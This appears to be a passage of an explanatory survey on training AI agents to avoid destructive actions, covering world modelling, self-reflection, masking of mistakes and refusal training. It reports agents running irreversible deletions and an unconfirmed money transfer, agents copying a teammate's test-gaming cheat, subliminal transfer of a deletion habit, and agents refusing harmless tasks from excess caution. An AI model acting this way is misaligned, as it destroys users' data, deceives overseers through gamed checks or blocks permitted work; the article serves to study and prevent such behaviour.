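In one example, a shopper has a budget of 20 dollars. The expert's action $a_i$ is to click on a blue shirt for 15 dollars, and the alternative is a red one for 30. The explanation $c_i^j$ is that the red shirt exceeds the budget. This gives the learner a rejected option and the reason for rejecting it, neither of which is in the demonstration.

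*What Broke & Why* warns against training agents to predict a tool's output, because they may then invent results instead of running the tool. Implicit world modelling trains agents to make such predictions, but it may avoid the problem because the predictions are separate exercises and the training ends with imitating the expert's actions.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. The scores are percentages of tasks completed, except for question answering, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

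| Environment | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Using software tools (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Question answering (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
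| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Web navigation (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also beat imitation in all eight environments with two other small models. Across the three models, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 18.4 points. Some of these gains amount to only a few tasks. On the web navigation test, for example, the model completed 14 of 165 tasks, compared with 8 under imitation.

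Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations and alternative actions. On the shopping tasks, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough for the method to beat imitation trained on all of them, and on the household tasks half was enough. World modelling kept improving as they added alternatives, while self-reflection worked best with about two to four per state. With more, the alternatives sometimes included actions that would also have succeeded, which weakened the contrast with the expert's action.

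The observed results seem to matter. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without considering alternatives or their results, its shopping score fell from 47.3 to 25.0 and its household score from 80.5 to 74.2. The researchers suggest that the model may have invented facts in these reasons. The comparison removed both the alternatives and the results, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Zhang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, treating the expert's action as preferred and the alternatives as rejected. This raised the scores to 53.1 and 82.8, less than either of their own methods did, and training collapsed within tens of steps.

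### A dangerous action can look successful

The method is attractive for avoiding disasters mainly because the learner proposes many of the alternatives, so they include mistakes it is likely to make and that an expert listing dangers might not think of. But the learner did not propose all of them. For world modelling on the household tasks, Zhang and colleagues drew eight permitted actions at random in each state, and for travel planning they tried every permitted action.

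One of their shopping examples shows why the next state can mislead. The user wants blue headphones, and the expert selects the blue version. If the agent instead clicks "Buy Now" before selecting a colour, the next state is a thank-you page for the purchase. Apart from a score the simulator adds, nothing on this page suggests a mistake. In a real shop, trying this alternative would also have spent someone's money.

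Deletions can look just as successful. After the agent ran `terraform destroy`, Grigorev still believed it was removing duplicates, and he discovered the loss only when he checked the course website. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines public reports of agents damaging files. Where the reports made clear when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately and 10% only later. In 40% of cases where recoverability was known, users couldn't recover everything. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents and found that failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until recovery was impossible.

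Luck can also keep a dangerous action from causing harm. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was instructed to transfer 5 million dollars from a personal bank account. The agent attempted the transfer without asking for confirmation, and it failed only because the account lacked the funds. A learner that trained on the next state would see an ordinary error message, much as a driver who carelessly passes a van sees an empty road if nobody is behind it.

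Even when an alternative is destructive, the training data may not distinguish it from a useless one. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to move a log file into an archive folder, and one alternative is `rm`, which deletes files. The world-modelling data describes `rm` as no help with the task, in the same words it uses for `pwd`, which only displays the current folder's name. The self-reflection is better because it explains that `rm` would remove a file the user wanted to move, but it doesn't mention that the deletion might be permanent.

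For an agent to learn by running a deletion that the expert avoided, developers need a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where damage doesn't affect the real one. The copy has to include whatever the deletion would damage. If a program on another server needs the file, the agent won't see the problem in a sandbox with only one server.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, avoid running the alternatives by having a language model predict their results. An evaluator gives each predicted result a cost $C_k$ from 0 to 100, based on progress and risk, and the method converts the costs into weights:

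$$w_k = \frac{e^{-C_k/10}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/10}}$$

If moving a folder has a penalty of 20 and deleting it has a penalty of 40, moving gets a weight of 0.88 and deleting gets 0.12. The agent considers these weights when it chooses an action. With one model, the method raised first-attempt success on household tasks to 65.7%, from 20.1% for a standard agent. With another model, it lowered success on science tasks from 34.4% to 32.2%. The tests didn't measure irreversible harm. The method predicts only one step ahead, and it guides the agent during a task without changing what the model has learned.

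Another weakness of self-reflection is that the model writes its own reasons. Zhang and colleagues tell the model which action the expert took and ask it to justify that action, so it may give a plausible but wrong reason. In one science example, the model writes that it isn't sure what the goal of its circuit is, but still recommends the expert's next connection. For web navigation, Zhang and colleagues discarded explanations that favoured a different action, which left 3,190 examples from 7,044 states, but this filter can't detect a bad reason for the expert's action.

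In one of their software-tool tests, the agent initially lacks the tool it needs and should recognise this instead of trying something else. Self-reflection lowered the score for two of the three models, from 5.3% to 2.7% and from 1.3% to zero, and raised it for the third from zero to 5.3%. These differences amount to a few tasks and could be due to chance. All the demonstrations came from tasks where the necessary tools were available, so the expert never had to decline one.

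### Do agents copy the mistakes in their training data?

Failed runs are another source of actions to avoid, and they require no new experiments, but behaviour cloning risks teaching the agent to repeat those actions. Successful runs carry some of this risk too. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains agents to analyse disaster maps and images, points out that a run can succeed because later steps made up for an earlier violation, and that imitating such a run teaches the agent to tolerate violations. It therefore replaces each wrong action with a corrected one for the same state. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model whose training data includes similar corrections at decisions where an earlier version tended to fail.

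Another remedy keeps the mistake in the record but leaves it out of the loss. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, first trained a small model on half of their expert runs. They let it attempt the remaining tasks while a larger model checked every step. When the small model made a mistake, the larger one wrote an explanation and a correction, and the run continued. They kept 708 runs that ended in success, combined them with the original half, and trained the small model again from the start with the loss

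$$L = -\sum_i \delta_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The agent's reasoning and action at step $i$ are $a_i$, and $h_i$ is everything before them. The factor $\delta_i$ is 0 for a mistake and 1 otherwise, so the model learns to write the correction after a mistake but not to make the mistake. Chen and colleagues call this partial masking, and they compared it with training on every step. The table shows average rewards, where 1 is complete success.

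| Test | All expert runs, no corrections | Corrected runs, mistakes masked | Corrected runs, nothing masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.565 | 0.618 | 0.595 |
| Household, familiar settings | 0.688 | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| Household, new settings | 0.652 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| Science, familiar settings | 0.650 | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| Science, new settings | 0.611 | 0.660 | 0.576 |

Masking helped on three tests, made no difference on one, and lowered the score on familiar household tasks by 0.1, or about 14 tasks out of 140, so copying mistakes was not always harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that the household tasks tolerate wrong actions, so an agent that explores more can still finish. Learning to explore this way would be risky for an agent that can delete a database. The corrections also come after the mistakes. In one example, the agent clicks on a green bath brush and then switches to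 the beige one the user wanted, but an agent can't correct a permanent deletion that way.

To find which mistakes to mask, *SWE-Lego* (2026) looks for error messages in coding runs. It then masks the actions that caused them, which improved performance by over 2 points. *Let It Flow* (2025) also masks actions that fail when the computer runs them. Both approaches work for mistyped commands, but a command that deletes the wrong folder usually runs without an error, so it would stay in the loss. If the task was to free up space, the run might also pass the final check.

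*AgentHER* (2026) reuses failed runs by changing the goal. A language model writes a new task that the run accomplished, and two others check that the task matches the run. A run that deleted the wrong folder could become a good demonstration of deleting that folder. The new description would be accurate, but it would remove the evidence that the deletion was a mistake.

Developers can instead label bad behaviour as bad. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in general. During training, the instructions described the model as a malicious assistant. Afterwards, without those instructions, it rarely behaved maliciously. But it had still learned the behaviour, and telling it that it was evil easily brought the behaviour back. Even telling it that it wrote insecure code did so to some extent. This means that a label mostly controls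 when the model uses the behaviour. A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions which produce more bad behaviour before training leave less of it afterwards. For agents, this suggests that a vague label on a dangerous command might work less well than one that clearly calls for such commands. Masking avoids training the model to produce the command, but doesn't directly teach it that the command is wrong.

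Removing every dangerous action from the training data may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer deletion, had it produce records of harmless tasks such as listing folders, and discarded every record that mentioned deletion or anything similar. They then trained a second model of the same type on the remaining records. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, its first real choice was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulation that carried out its commands, 33.9% of its runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

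The first of these results varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs, and the teacher was an extreme case the researchers created deliberately. Dang and colleagues add that the filter itself may have left a pattern in the data. Still, their results suggest that records with no visible faults can pass on a careless expert's habits, so developers also need to know how the expert behaves on other tasks.

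### Learning to refuse too much

Training against dangerous actions can also make an agent refuse harmless ones. If deletions appear in the training data only as mistakes, the agent might refuse to empty a recycling bin. Chen and colleagues raise a related problem with methods that train an agent to avoid entire failed runs. A failed run may begin with several correct steps, which the agent would also learn to avoid.

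Researchers try to prevent this by including examples in which the agent should act. *AgentBoundary* (2026) trains a model to correct an agent's reasoning before it acts. When the reasoning would lead to harm, the model learns to make the smallest change that blocks the harm. When the agent refuses a harmless task because of alarming words, the model learns to correct the reasoning so that the agent resumes the task. It also learns to leave sound reasoning unchanged in examples that contain sensitive words. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) takes a simpler approach and mixes 36 safety examples with 20 ordinary ones.

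In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a language model compares two runs of the same task and picks the safer one, and the agent learns from this preference. The tasks include harmful requests, harmless ones, and some that the agent could carry out safely or unsafely. The third type is closest to the Terraform clean-up, where refusing to delete anything would have left the duplicates in place.

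Caution can last once an agent has learned it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) first trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains remained. This is reassuring if the caution is justified, but needless caution might be just as hard to remove.

### Agents that saw a rejected cheat

An agent can also encounter a bad example while it is working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

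Rejecting the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since 34% is well below 94%, though it is also far above 4%. One likely reason the cheat still spread is that agents could learn from it how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

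An explanation worked better in some cases. When an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents cheating fell from 54 of 84 to 18. But in another experiment, where the cheat had already been accepted in the shared record, 82% cheated despite a warning.

The models' weights were fixed, so these experiments show the effect of exposure during operation, not what a model would learn by training on rejected examples. They are more relevant to agents that look up earlier failures while they work, as Lu and colleagues' agent does. A note that a past command was rejected may also remind the agent that the command exists.

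### One record of a disk clean-up

In a hypothetical record, the task is to free space on a server's 500 GB disk, which holds 480 GB of files. The `cache` folder holds 60 GB of temporary files, and `old_exports` holds 180 GB that nobody has changed for over a year. The expert deletes `cache`, which leaves the disk 84% full.

| Field | Entry | What existing methods supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | `old_exports` sounds unused, but a program opened its files last month | The ordinary record includes the dates if the expert listed them, and self-reflection may point them out |
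| Tempting command | `rm -rf /data/old_exports` | Early experience, if the model proposes it, or a failed run |
| Predicted loss | The monthly invoices will fail in three weeks, and there is no other copy of the files | A written explanation or an imagined result, if the model knows about the invoices |
| Check made | Searched the settings files for the folder's name and found it in the invoicing program | The ordinary record, because the search was a command |
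| Margin kept | Copied `cache` to another server and kept the copy until after the next invoices | The ordinary record shows the copying but not the reason |

The check finds a particular danger, while the backup protects against any that the expert missed. Hazard awareness and risk awareness in driving differ in much the same way. How long to keep the backup depends on how long a loss could go unnoticed. After an agent deleted a customer's database in a separate incident, the hosting company Railway made deletions by outside programs reversible for 48 hours, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. That would be too short if nobody noticed the loss until the invoices failed three weeks later.

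The predicted loss is the hardest field to fill. If an agent using early experience ran the tempting command in a sandbox, the next state would be a disk 60% full, which looks better than the expert's 84%. A model asked to explain why the expert's choice was better would find no reason in either result. It could learn the real reason if the expert wrote it down, or if the sandbox included the invoicing program and kept running until the next invoices were due.
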